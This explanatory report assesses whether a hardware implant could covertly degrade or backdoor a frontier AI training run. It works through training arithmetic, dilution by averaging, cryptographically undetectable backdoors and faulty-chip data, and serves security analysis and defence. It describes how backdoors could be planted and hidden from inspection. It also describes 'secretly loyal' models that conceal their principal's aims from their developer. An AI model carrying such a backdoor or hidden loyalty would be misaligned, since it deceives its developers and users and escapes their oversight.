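# Whether a hardware implant could covertly steer or backdoor a frontier AI training run

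## The question and the background it needs

A hardware implant is a malicious chip, circuit or firmware change that someone hides in equipment before or during delivery (firmware is the low-level software stored in a device's chips). A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are trained on very large clusters of specialised chips, and these clusters contain parts from suppliers all over the world. Could an implant in such a cluster give the finished model a behaviour the attacker chose, without the developer noticing, or could it only slow, degrade or stop the run?

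An attacker could aim for sabotage, which means a worse model or a slower or failed run, or for subversion, which means a model that behaves as the attacker chose. Sabotage requires little, because almost any well-placed error harms the developer. Subversion is much harder, because many small errors would have to add up to one particular behaviour in a system that the attacker probably cannot observe.

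There is no publicly known attempt to subvert a frontier training run with a hardware implant, so the answer has to come from theory, records of faulty chips, laboratory attacks on small models, and cases of states tampering with other machinery.

### One step of training

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. The cluster draws a batch, which is a sample of the training data. In the forward pass, the model uses multiplication and addition to compute predictions from the batch; a language model predicts the next fragment of text. A formula turns the difference between the predictions and the correct answers into one number, the error. The backward pass works through the same arithmetic in reverse to find the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the error. Machines that processed different data average their gradients, and software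 called the optimizer uses the average to change every weight slightly. At intervals the cluster saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's records from which the run can restart.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which starts at 2, and predicts *wx* from an input *x*. The true rule is "multiply by 3". One machine works on the input 3 and predicts 6, but the right answer *y* is 9. If the error is the squared gap, (6 − 9)² = 9, the gradient is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*) = 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18. The gradient is negative because the error falls as *w* rises. A second machine works on the input 1, predicts 2 where the right answer is 3, and gets a gradient of −2. The optimizer multiplies the average gradient, −10, by a small step size, say 0.01, and subtracts the result from *w*, which moves from 2 to 2.10. A frontier run does the same for billions of weights at once.

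Large runs use more elaborate optimizers than this. A common one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. These averages are called the optimizer state, and they carry the effects of an error into later steps. At Adam's default settings, a gigantic false value in the averaged gradient, however large it is, moves a weight only about as far as thirty full-size steps would. The weight then barely moves for thousands of steps while the inflated average of squares fades.

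Training runs save checkpoints because hardware breaks. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that failures in the largest AI data centres happen daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. Restarting from a checkpoint limits how much work is lost, but it doesn't fix a wrong number that went undetected, because the checkpoint contains the wrong number too.

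### Many machines, one model

The two machines in the example used data parallelism: each held a full copy of the model, each processed different data, and they averaged their gradients. Suppose an implant in the first machine reverses the sign of its gradient, so that −18 becomes +18. The average becomes +8, and the weight falls to 1.92 instead of rising to 2.10. This sabotage requires no knowledge of what the model is for, but its effect is temporary. If the next step is computed correctly on the same data, the weight rises to 2.028, so the implant has set the run back by a little under two steps. If it reversed the sign at every step, it would drive the weight ever further from 3, which would wreck the model and be hard to miss.

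Each machine matters less as the number of copies grows. With *N* copies, a change to one machine's gradient changes the average by only 1/*N* as much. If one machine in a thousand reports +10 while the rest report −10, the average is −9.98 and the weight ends at 2.0998 rather than 2.10. To move the average to +10, that machine would have to report 19,990, about two thousand times the normal size.

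An implant could avoid this dilution entirely by altering gradients after they are added together rather than before. The machines compute their average through an operation called all-reduce, which adds up every machine's gradients and returns the total to all of them. In a common arrangement, each machine finishes the sum for one slice of the weights and passes the result on. If an implant altered that finished slice, every copy of the model would receive the same wrong value, so comparing the copies afterwards would not reveal the change. However, the implant could alter only the slice that its own machine finishes.

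Frontier models are also too big for one chip to hold, so developers combine data parallelism with pipeline parallelism, in which different machines hold different layers of the model. If a model's eighty layers are split evenly into eight stages, a machine in the fourth stage holds layers 31 to 40. It receives intermediate numbers from the third stage, transforms them and sends them to the fifth. On the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. The text enters at the first stage, and the model's output is compared with the right answer at the last. An implant in a middle stage therefore has access only to long lists of numbers, not to the input or output in readable form. What those numbers mean depends on what the other layers have learned so far, so it shifts as training goes on.

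### Where an implant could sit, and why an air gap does not remove it

An implant could sit in the accelerator (the chip, often a graphics processor, that does the arithmetic), its memory, the network card that carries gradients between machines, or the management controller. Each server's management controller is a small separate computer that administrators use to restart and update the server. Firmware in these parts runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and Guo and Tomlinson note that it survives reinstalling the system and replacing the disks.

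Definitions of hardware tampering often cover more than attacks that change what a model learns. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes cables, cooling and power systems that attackers alter before installation, and MITRE's *Hardware Supply Chain* includes parts built to fail after a set time or under set conditions. These can stop a training run, but to change what the model learns, an attacker has to alter the numbers in the training computation.

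The use of implants for spying is well documented. According to an internal document quoted in The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers, fitted them with implants and sent them on to the buyers.

An air gap is the physical separation of a network from other networks. It keeps out intruders who would arrive over the internet, but it does not stop an implant that is already inside equipment the operator installs on the network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attack by the most capable states, requires inspection, tamper protection and acceptance tests for accelerators as well as an air-gapped network for training. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that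 bypasses every other security mechanism.

The air gap does prevent the attacker from sending instructions, so the implant has to work from what its designers built into it and what it can detect on the spot. The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019) reproduces a leaked page from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki, whose contributors point out that an implanted machine still needs some path to the internet to send out stolen data. That is a serious obstacle for a spy, but it matters less to someone who wants to corrupt a model, since the developer will eventually carry the model across the gap and release it.

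Most commercial training probably happens without any such separation. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI changed its practice in October 2026, after a series of incidents, so that models have no internet access during training. This measure is meant to contain the models and does not address what is inside the hardware.

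### From a halted run to a loyal model

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists both "model corruption" and "backdoor insertion" among the things malicious circuits in accelerators can enable, though the two are very different achievements. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish model sabotage, in which attackers degrade a model's capabilities, from model subversion, in which they embed behaviours that make the model itself advance their interests. Banerjee and Aarne have mostly poisoned training data in mind, but their distinction is between results, so it also applies to an implant. They leave attacks that merely slow development out of scope, though they call them quite plausible, and those attacks are the natural starting point for an implant.

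The easiest outcome to cause is interruption, where machines crash, the run stalls, and the developer loses days. The next easiest is degraded capability, where the run finishes but the model is less able or less efficient than it should have been. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy to catch with benchmarks (standard tests of ability). Banerjee is more cautious in a less formal post on the same subject. An attack might hurt performance in real use without lowering benchmark scores, and a developer who did see a drop might struggle to find its source.

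Banerjee and Aarne rate broad bias as the least worrying form of subversion. The attacker pushes the model in a chosen direction, for example towards one government's positions whenever politics comes up. This bias shows in ordinary use, so evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive topics.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, pattern or circumstance that the attacker chose. Banerjee's example is a coding model that writes insecure code when the input contains the text "var_47". Such a model can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger, but the backdoor affects only codebases that contain that text. A trigger as common as "any American codebase" would do far more damage, though Banerjee thinks testers would quite plausibly find it before release.

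The most extreme case is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests without waiting for a trigger. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances its principal's interests while concealing this from other legitimate actors, including its developer. The model can act on its loyalty under narrow or broad conditions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that researchers have deliberately built narrow versions, but leaves open whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that existing models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for anyone, and expected that to change soon. They also wrote that the difference between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is mainly how capable the model is, so the same tampering might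 produce a backdoor in a weaker model and a secret loyalty in a stronger one.

### What an implant would have to achieve

Four requirements separate these outcomes: reach, precision, knowledge of the training setup, and stealth.

Reach means that the implant's changes get into the final weights and stay there. The equipment first has to arrive in the right cluster, which the Intellipedia contributors describe as a separate planning problem. The change then has to survive averaging with results from uncompromised machines, later training steps that counteract it, and restarts from older checkpoints. Interruption needs hardly any of this, because one badly timed crash is enough. Subversion does need it, but the difficulty varies, because later training directly corrects only errors that show up on the training data. It may do little to remove an existing behaviour whose trigger never occurs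 in that data.

Creating the chosen behaviour requires precision. The one-weight model had two directions, up and down. In a model with a hundred billion weights, a direction is a list of a hundred billion numbers, and nearly all such lists either have no noticeable effect or damage the model generally. The attacker needs one of the few that produce the chosen behaviour and, for a backdoor, leave everything else unchanged.

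*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) illustrates how hard it is for a circuit to steer a model by itself. The paper concerns chips that run finished models, which is an easier setting than training. Even there, the attacker edits the model's weights to add the behaviour and uses the hardware only to inject a signal that activates it. This is because hardware that had to steer the model alone would need to store and apply a large amount of information about the behaviour.

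To be precise, an attacker must know the model's architecture, which layers and which slice of the weights a given machine holds, the number format, the optimizer, and the order of the data. *HAMLOCK* (2025), another attack that divides a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it, assumes the attacker has full access to the architecture and the weights. But the weights change at every training step, and they don't yet exist when the chip's designers finish their work. Thiergart and colleagues tell laboratories that protective features take years to develop and must be in the design before manufacture. The same constraints apply to a malicious circuit. Malicious firmware can be added later, but its machine may also do a different job from one restart to the next, as the cluster's software routes work around broken parts.

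A covert attack also has to avoid detection in several places at once. The implant has to escape inspection, which *HAMLOCK* describes as strict limits on a circuit's area, delay and power use, so that it blends into normal manufacturing variation. Its effects on the run's error curve have to stay within what engineers expect, although the occasional faulty chip that silently returns wrong results provides some cover. For subversion, the trained model's behaviour also has to pass the developer's tests. An attacker can overcome averaging by planting implants in more machines, but each additional implant is another one that an inspector might find in a shipment.

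## What theory says about planting a behaviour through altered arithmetic

A training step in a tampered cluster differs from an ordinary one by a single term:

*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) − *η*(*g* + *δ*)

Here *w*(*t*) is the list of all the weights after step *t*, and *η* is the step size, which was 0.01 in the one-weight example. The averaged gradient *g* and *δ*, which is whatever the implant adds to it, are both lists with one entry per weight. In a clean cluster every entry of *δ* is zero.

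Over a whole run, the implant directly changes the weights by −*η* times the sum of all its *δ*s. It also changes them indirectly, because a model with shifted weights produces different gradients from then on. This indirect effect mostly works against the attacker.

### Why a blind error does not steer

Suppose moving the weights some distance in one particular direction would give the model the behaviour the attacker wants. Any change to the weights moves them in that direction by the length of the change multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the change and the direction. The cosine falls from 1 when the two are perfectly aligned to 0 when they are at right angles, where a change of any size makes no progress towards the behaviour.

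A push in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√*d* with the attacker's direction, where *d* is the number of weights. If *d* directions are at right angles to one another and one of them is the attacker's, the squares of the push's cosines with them add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. A random push favours none of these directions, so each square averages 1/*d*. The typical cosine is about 0.7 with two weights and about one in a million with a trillion. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives precise versions of a result it calls folklore, that random high-dimensional vectors are nearly always almost at right angles. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the same 1/√*d*.

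Repetition widens the gap between aimed and random shifts. Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and the implant shifts the weights by one unit at each step. If every shift is perfectly aimed, the model moves 10,000 units in the attacker's direction. If every shift is in a new random direction, most of them cancel out, and the model ends up about 100 units off course but only about 0.0001 units in the attacker's direction. A stuck circuit that repeats one random error moves the model 0.01 units in the attacker's direction, but it also moves it 10,000 units in an irrelevant direction, which would probably ruin the model long before the run ended.

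This is the main reason to expect blind faults to degrade a model rather than steer it. Real faults aren't uniformly random, and a broken circuit might affect the same few thousand weights every time. But that helps the attacker only if the chosen behaviour happens to depend on those weights.

A more serious objection is that many different sets of weights could produce the same behaviour. If *k* independent directions would all work, the useful share of a random push rises to about √(*k*/*d*). For a trillion weights, *k* would have to be ten billion before that share reached a tenth. Yet random changes improve large models surprisingly often. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several pretrained language models, which had between half a billion and 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often a random change improved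 its score on a given task. When they tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 and had the resulting models vote, the results mostly matched or beat those of standard training methods.

Random changes to a large model can be useful, but Gan and Isola tested every change and discarded the bad ones. If an implant makes one blind change, nobody tests whether it is a good one. A typical change also helped with some tasks and hurt others, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. In models without much prior training, good changes were still rare.

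The behaviour the attacker wants also matters. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, adapted 18 language models to new tasks by adding one list of numbers at each layer, the same for every input. This worked as well as LoRA, a standard method that trains a much larger set of extra weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the lists totalled about 40,000 numbers. Gröger and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already had the ability and needed only a small change to use it.

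They also split LoRA's changes into a part common to all inputs and a part that varied. The common part alone kept 88% of the gain for traits such as answering in a given language or persona, and 74% for arbitrary rules such as a letter cipher, which the model could learn only from the new data. A backdoor triggered by a meaningless string looks more like the cipher, and a general political slant more like the persona. If that comparison holds, the slant takes less information to specify, although it is also the kind of subversion that testers find most easily.

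### How small an aimed change can be

If the weights move in the right direction, they may not have to move far. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) derived the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen change in the model's output. For a single input, the size of that weight change is how far the layer's output must move, divided by the magnitude of the layer's input vector.

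For example, a layer with two weights and one output might receive the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The smallest change to the weights that raises the output by 1 is (0.12, 0.16), which adds 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1. That change has length 0.2, or 1 divided by the input's length. Rotating it by a right angle gives (0.16, −0.12), which has the same length but changes the output by 0.16 × 3 − 0.12 × 4 = 0.

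The same example shows how a backdoor can stay hidden. If (3, 4) is the trigger and ordinary inputs look like (4, −3), the aimed change raises the output for the trigger by 1 and leaves the output for ordinary inputs unchanged. Real inputs don't separate so neatly, but *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) contains a related argument that, in a simple two-class model, the necessary change is small if the trigger is strong and sits in a feature that hardly varies in normal data, such as a rare word or the blank corner of an image.

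The exact formula doesn't strictly apply to large language models, because it assumes one can run the later layers backwards, at least locally. For networks that don't meet this assumption, Evans and Tanner give a lower bound on how far the weights must move to change the answer. A classifier picks the answer with the highest score, and its margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the runner-up's. The weights must move by at least the margin divided by the product of √2 and *L*, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights do.

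One test deleted more and more of an image classifier's weights and tracked its answer for a single image. The margin was 2.55 and *L* was about 564, so the bound was roughly 0.003. The answer flipped only when the total change reached 0.09, nearly thirty times the bound. Some of that gap may come from the bound being loose, but a gap is also expected when the change isn't aimed at that image.

They also found that spreading a change across several layers made the total smaller. This makes an attack harder for an implant confined to one stage of the pipeline, but doesn't rule one out.

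The theory therefore gives some support to the idea that a small alteration could be enough, but much less to the idea that the attack is feasible. To apply the formula, the attacker needs the numbers that enter the layer and a full description of everything after it. Evans and Tanner planted their own working backdoors by poisoning 20% of the training examples and rewriting the training objective.

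### Where averaging stops protecting the run

If one copy of the model among 1,000 adds *δ* to its own gradient, the averaged gradient changes by only *δ*/1000. An aimed error as large as the ordinary gradient then needs a thousand steps to push the weights as far as one undiluted step would. Frontier runs have many thousands of steps, so dilution slows an aimed attack but does not prevent it. If every accelerator in the cluster has the same malicious circuit and makes the same error, there is no dilution, and the average changes by the whole of *δ*.

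Gradient clipping limits the damage a very large error can do in one step, but the error can still take over the step's direction. Developers set a maximum length for the gradient and shrink anything longer to fit, so that one unusual batch can't wreck the model. They usually do this after averaging. Suppose the clean average has length 1, the maximum is also 1, and an error from one machine still has length 100 after the division by 1,000. Clipping shrinks the sum to length 1. If the error was at right angles to the clean gradient, it now makes up nearly all of the step, and the clean gradient contributes about a hundredth of what it should. Anyone who logs the gradient's length before clipping would see it jump from 1 to about 100.

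Adam can undo dilution less noticeably because it rescales each weight's gradient by its typical size. Suppose the clean gradients for some weight hover around zero with a typical size of 0.000001, and one machine in a thousand steadily adds 0.01. After averaging, the addition is 0.00001, which is ten times the clean signal, so Adam moves the weight at almost full speed in the direction of the error. Weights that matter to most of the training data have a much stronger clean signal, so dilution works as expected for them.

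Averaging does not dilute errors that arise after it, such as those in the finished slices of the all-reduce. An error in the stored weights is also not scaled by the step size *η*, because it changes the model directly rather than through the optimizer. DeepVenom, a laboratory attack, creates such errors by flipping bits in the memory that holds a model's weights during training.

Clipping, rescaling and late errors all weaken the dilution argument, but they don't affect the direction argument because none of them helps the attacker choose *δ*.

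### Forgetting

After an implant plants a behaviour, the rest of the run keeps updating the same weights. In the one-weight example, the averaged gradient is 10 × (*w* − 3), so each clean step removes a tenth of the distance between the weight and its correct value of 3. A displacement of 1 shrinks to 0.9 after one step and to about 0.005 after fifty. This is a simple case of forgetting, in which later training erases something the weights held before.

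Together, forgetting and dilution can limit how far an attack moves a weight. Suppose one copy in a thousand adds 10 to its gradient at every step. This shifts the weight by 0.0001 per step, while the clean gradient reverses a tenth of the accumulated displacement at each step. The two effects balance at a displacement of 0.001, so a longer run moves the weight no further.

But training pulls the weights back only if the displacement causes errors on the training data. Without those errors, the displacement would reach 1 after ten thousand steps, a thousand times the ceiling. In the two-weight layer, training on the input (4, −3) can change the weights only in proportion to (4, −3), so it can't undo a change planted along (3, 4). A backdoor has this kind of protection if its trigger doesn't occur in the data, but a broad bias that contradicts the data does not.

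In a deep network the protection is only partial, because ordinary inputs overlap a little with the trigger and many optimizers shrink every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. The earlier layers also keep changing, so the numbers that the trigger produces inside the model can drift away from the pattern that the planted change was built to match. This drift is worst early in a run, when the model changes fastest. A change made late in the run has less training to survive, but the attacker then has to know when the run is near its end, and the change must still survive the further rounds of training that developers do after the main run.

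In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edited backdoors into the weights of trained image classifiers. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in some set-ups but did not reliably do so in others. Extra training of a small classifier is a far milder test than the rest of a frontier run, so the result is at most weak evidence that a change planted midway would last.

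### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that in some cases a developer could not find a backdoor in a model's weights by examining the model. The paper uses the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly altering the application.

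The first construction works for any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if it is. Without the secret signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. This property is called black-box undetectability because it holds against testers who can only try inputs. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who inspected the model's internals might still notice the signature checker.

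The second construction survives even that, a guarantee called white-box undetectability. It applies to an older type of model that multiplies each input by a large table of random numbers, takes cosines of the results and learns only how to weight them. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Plotted as points, untampered numbers form a smooth round cloud, while the tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers stacked along a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the model's answer.

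An inspector who knew the secret direction would see the layers at once. One who guesses at random will look almost exactly at right angles to it and see a smooth cloud. An attacker who doesn't know the direction faces the same difficulty. Inspectors can do better than guess, so the proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), the problem of telling the layered cloud from the smooth one. A fast solution to CLWE would also give a fast quantum method for finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

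That assumption still stands as of early December 2026. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. CLWE rests on lattices in general, without that structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reports in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical foundation of these lattices. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, but they describe these weaknesses as unrelated to the lattice papers.

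Goldwasser and colleagues also have a variant for a simple neural network. It relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network of links. When the group is small enough, nobody has an efficient method for that either, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026).

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness of the CLWE backdoor: someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model at least as well. They describe another backdoor, for deep networks, that gives its owner a large advantage and that no one could reliably detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power. It too requires tampering only with random numbers, but the network's first layer has to be a random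 table that training never changes.

Choudhary and colleagues studied models closer to those in ordinary use. Their backdoors worked on more than 93% of triggered images in one standard dataset but lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. They proved, under the same kind of assumption as the neural-network variant, that no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal the backdoors. Another construction covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the cryptographic tools it needs far from practical.

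In all of this work the attacker is the trainer, or somebody else with full control of the weights, who knows the architecture, chooses when to act and can check the result. An implant has none of these advantages. The constructions that tamper only with random numbers look like the best fit for an implant, because hardware can supply random numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes the CLWE version, built with ordinary scientific software, and reports that statistical tests could not distinguish it from a clean model.

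But training a frontier model changes practically all of its initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive that. They did prove that a trainer can make any network immune to further training, and so protect a signature-based backdoor, by making the gradient zero. However, an implant that did this mid-run would stop the model from learning anything else.

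These theorems matter more for detecting backdoors than for planting them. They show that finding no backdoor in a model's weights doesn't prove that the model has none, but they don't show how an implant could plant one.

### An implant designed before the model

An implant's designers have to finish it before the weights exist, and often before anyone has designed the model. Developers may train several models on one cluster, and they order the equipment before they have settled the design of every model. Architectures and number formats change between generations. The sixteen bits that stand for 1 in bfloat16, a format common in training, stand for 1.875 in the older float16. If the cluster is air-gapped, nobody can send the implant a correction when any of this changes.

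One response is to store the necessary knowledge in the implant. This need not take much space. A complete direction for a trillion weights would fill two terabytes at sixteen bits per entry, but the fixed lists that Gröger and colleagues used for their 1.5-billion-weight model would fit into about 80 kilobytes. However, such numbers are specific to one set of weights. Two runs that start from different random weights can learn the same feature and store it in different places. A direction computed on a practice model would probably be little better than random in the real one, and the one-in-a-million cosine would apply again. The exception is a run that starts from weights the attacker already has, for example because the developer is training a public model further or because a spy has stolen a checkpoint. Even then, someone has to get the new information into the implant before the run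 begins.

Alternatively, the implant could work out the direction on site. The obvious way is to run examples of the desired behaviour through the model and compute a gradient, as the cluster does. This requires all the model's layers, and the implant's machine may hold only a few. Researchers have planted a backdoor from a single pipeline stage, but they controlled everything that the stage computed. A small hidden circuit has nowhere near that capacity. Malicious firmware controlling a whole accelerator comes closer, but the extra work takes time, and in synchronised training a slow machine delays all the others. The implant would also have no easy way to check whether the behaviour had taken hold, and Gan and Isola's random guesses were useful only because the researchers could check them.

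The remaining option is to attack something that changes little from one model to another. Sabotage has many such options, since crashes, delays and noise harm any run. For subversion, the most promising target is the training data. If an implant altered examples before the forward pass, the cluster itself would compute the gradient that moves the model towards reproducing them, so the attacker would not need to know which direction to push the weights. This would work with any architecture and number format.

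This approach has its own difficulties. The implant would need some way to recognise the relevant text, which reaches the accelerators as numbered fragments (tokens), and the developer also chooses the numbering. Only machines that handle the text could recognise it, and each of them processes a small share of the examples.

The attacker would also give up the strongest kind of concealment. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if a model can learn a secret trigger purely from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. This result is of little help to a developer who suspects nothing and has no such examples. An implant of this kind would in effect poison the training data from inside the cluster, and its chance of success would depend largely on how few altered examples are enough to plant the behaviour.

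## What natural hardware faults do to training runs

Arithmetic errors occur in training runs even without an attack. Some chips return wrong results without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The causes include defects that factory tests missed and circuits that wear out with use. Faulty chips in training clusters provide evidence about the effects of undirected tampering, and operators have seen enough of them to publish figures.

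### How often it happens

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's fleet can silently corrupt data even though they passed the manufacturer's tests. If the same rate held for accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 would contain about 100 faulty ones, though many would make errors only on particular calculations.

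Companies that train large models usually count incidents rather than faulty chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), and attributes six of them, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption. For its first Gemini models, Google estimated one such event every week or two, as cited in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the cluster repeated about 0.25% of training steps because of suspected corruption, and that 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is roughly one confirmed case per 6,700 steps.

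The newest figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitored the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and a cluster of 100,000 would have more than one a day. Meta's six cases work out to about half that rate, but Meta counted only faults that interrupted the run, and just three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure.

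Removing bad chips helps, since 13 of the 18 incidents fell in the first half of the monitoring period, but new ones keep appearing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests before deployment caught only a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed cases. Another 40% surfaced after about a year of service.

The faults are erratic. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Zheng and colleagues found defective GPUs that failed every time they repeated the relevant work, and others that failed about once in a hundred million repeats. Some failed only on inputs within a certain range. One gave results off by less than a thousandth. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked the same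 as on healthy GPUs, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective ones.

### Faulty machines beside healthy ones

Ma and colleagues compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption with 15 that had passed. They trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy machine at the same time, with the same data in the same order, using software that makes every calculation repeatable to the last bit. The healthy machines all produced identical results, so any difference on a faulty machine came from its hardware.

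The researchers first compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component that make up a layer, with the correct output. They replaced any wrong value with the right one before the calculation continued. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the numbers leaving the attention blocks in the forward pass were wrong. On ten of the twelve, the average share of wrong numbers stayed below 0.02% for every type of block. The errors came in bursts. At one machine's worst moment, the wrong values in the backward pass were off by an average of trillions of times the correct value.

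Next, they let the errors run through a whole training step, compared the resulting gradients with the correct ones, and reset the faulty machine's weights before the following step. The gradients were much less affected than the individual values. In the worst step on the worst machine, the gradient error was 5.1% of the correct gradient's magnitude. On 12 of the 15 machines, it stayed below 2%.

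Finally, they trained without any corrections. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, followed nearly the same curve on every machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine. On most machines they drifted about equally fast, even though some machines made far more errors than others. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors only put the run on a different path, and that the shape of the problem determines how fast the paths separate.

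Even when faults changed the course of training, the resulting model was usually just as good. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, by training it further on narrow tasks. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%, and nearly all the models from faulty machines came within a percentage point of that. Their answers differed from the healthy model's on up to about 6% of the questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, so in this respect the faults mattered no more than the order of the data.

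The one exception was that the loss jumped on three of the faulty machines during this task. Two of the runs had time to recover, but the third jump came near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong.

Each of these runs used only one machine, so no healthy copies diluted the errors. That makes the mild results more impressive, but the models were small and the runs short. Ma and colleagues saw no jumps in loss when they trained from scratch, but operators of large runs have seen them. Lei and colleagues show one such jump in a job with around 10,000 GPUs, where a single incident sharply increased both the loss and the gradient's length.

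A follow-up, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (2025), suggests that the harm from faults depends on step size, the stage of training and model size. Pei, Lausen and Karypis trained models on 12 faulty machines. With cautious settings, the worst final loss was only 0.17% higher than on healthy hardware. With a step size ten times as large, five machines ended up clearly worse, and on one of them training broke down altogether. The same large step size caused almost no harm when the run started from a healthy checkpoint saved after the first 2,000 steps, so the early part of a run seems to be the most fragile. One machine made no errors with the standard model, but with a much wider one it produced undefined values that stopped the run.

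### Faults that researchers placed themselves

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped chosen bits in a healthy GPU's matrix multiplications. This let them choose where the errors fell, which researchers using faulty machines can't do. The numbers were in bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's scale) and seven for the digits. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

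Most faults in the forward pass caused a brief disturbance at worst. Faults in the backward pass did much more damage, because a wrong gradient is applied directly to the weights. In some runs, the gradient's length jumped from its normal value of about 2 to anywhere between 100 and 10¹⁹. Clipping, which shrinks the gradient to a permitted length, contained most of these jumps. But when the length became infinite, clipping turned every entry into zero, so the model learned nothing from that step's data. In a large cluster, one faulty machine could waste a step's work on thousands of others this way.

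The damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. In a model with 60 million weights, a fault in one step out of a thousand left the final loss at 4.30, the same as in a clean run. A fault in one step out of a hundred raised it to 4.33, one in ten to 4.77, and a fault at every step to 7.38. Even the lowest of these rates is several times the rate Google confirmed in its own run.

Altenbernd and colleagues then tested a remedy. Their software measures how much the weights change at each step and recomputes the step if that amount jumps. They trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every hundred steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps.

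| Weights in the model | Final loss, clean run | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
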